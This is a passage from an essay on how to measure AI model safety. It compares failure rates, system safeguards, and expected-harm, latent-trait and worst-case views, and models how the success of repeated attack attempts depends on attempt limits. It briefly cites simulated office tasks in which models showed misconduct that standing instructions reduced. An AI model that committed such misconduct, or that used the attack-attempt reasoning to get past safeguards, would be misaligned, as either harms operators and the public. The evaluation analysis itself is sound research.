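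They make a similar argument about disinformation. According to research they cite, true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise real news stories for someone who adds the misleading context.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. They consider it important that models refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also think it makes sense to study models when the danger is that people will rely on wrong legal or medical advice. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. This is a reasonable position on where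 to put safeguards, but it does not settle what a failure rate measures.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which also depends on the safeguards against it. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in an ocean liner. A model's unsafe responses are also a hazard, and the harm they cause depends on safeguards such as response filters, checks on users' accounts and email scanners. A failure rate from a test of the model alone doesn't account for these safeguards.

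A test that leaves out filters and account checks may still show which of two models is safer in use. An operator who replaces model B with model A keeps the same users, filters and account checks. If these stop the same share of each model's failures, the model that is safer in the test is also safer in use. If they stop different shares, the ranking can reverse. Suppose A gives unsafe responses to 1% of prompts and B to 3%, but the filter stops half of A's unsafe responses and 90% of B's, because B's are crude. Users then see unsafe responses to 0.5% of prompts with A and 0.3% with B.

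For this reason, operators should test each model inside the system they will run. They should also use the same settings and standing instructions, which can more than halve a model's rate of misconduct, as OpenAI's simulated office tasks showed. Garcia-Lorite and Merino say their results hold only for the model, prompt and configuration tested, and that extending them to others requires new evidence. A failure rate therefore describes a model in a particular system on a particular prompt mix. If harm comes from what people later do with harmless-looking responses, testers will miss it even when they test the whole system, unless they track how the responses are used.

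### Three views of safety

Researchers who disagree about the average often have different ideas of what safety is.

| View | What it measures | Who uses it | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Failures on a stated prompt mix, weighted by severity | Garcia-Lorite and Merino; OpenAI's simulated deployments, without severity weights | Choosing a model for a known service; planning for the number of failures |
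| Latent trait | A score that predicts responses to many prompts | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues; Spagliardi and colleagues | Comparing models on linked tests; shortening tests |
| Worst case | The riskiest prompt, or the chance that any attempt succeeds | Jones and colleagues; Angell and colleagues; Schwarzer and Niekum | Deciding whether to release a model that could contribute to a catastrophe; setting limits on use |

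The expected-harm view best fits ordinary commercial decisions, where an operator is choosing between a few models and has a mix of prompts and some idea of how much harm different failures would do. The view also lets better results on one kind of prompt offset worse results on another, which is appropriate when the harms are comparable and many. It is least convincing when a single failure could kill thousands of people, because the probability of that failure and the weight given to it are then both guesses, and their product can be almost anything.

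The latent-trait view treats safety as a lasting characteristic of the model that its responses to particular prompts reveal imperfectly. It appeals to researchers who want to know whether a training method produces safer models in general, before anyone has decided how to use them. But no single score can represent models B and C, because each is safer on a different kind of prompt. Separate scores for the factors behind models' benchmark results would help, but choosing between models with different strengths would again require weights.

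Jones and colleagues start from the possibility that, for high-stakes risks, one failure could be catastrophic. This is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because thousands of safe answers to other people don't make up for one that enables an attack.

However, the literal worst case can't distinguish between models. Unrestricted random sampling gives almost any response a probability above zero, so every model would eventually fail. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. A useful worst-case measure needs a limit, such as the worst result from a million prompts from a stated source or the chance that an attack succeeds within 1,000 attempts.

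The choice of limit can also change which model looks safer. Of the two models with a 1% failure rate, the first always fails on 1% of prompts, so its worst prompt has a 100% chance of failure. The second has a 1% chance of failure on every prompt. But with 100 attempts per prompt, an attacker would succeed on 63% of prompts with the second model and only 1% with the first. An attacker who can use any prompt that works would prefer the first model, while one who needs the answer to a particular question would usually prefer the second.

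Operators can partly control how many times a user attempts a dangerous request. If the request has a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt, a user who can try it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending accounts after 20 attempts lowers that chance to 2%, but a user who can open 50 accounts still gets 1,000 attempts.
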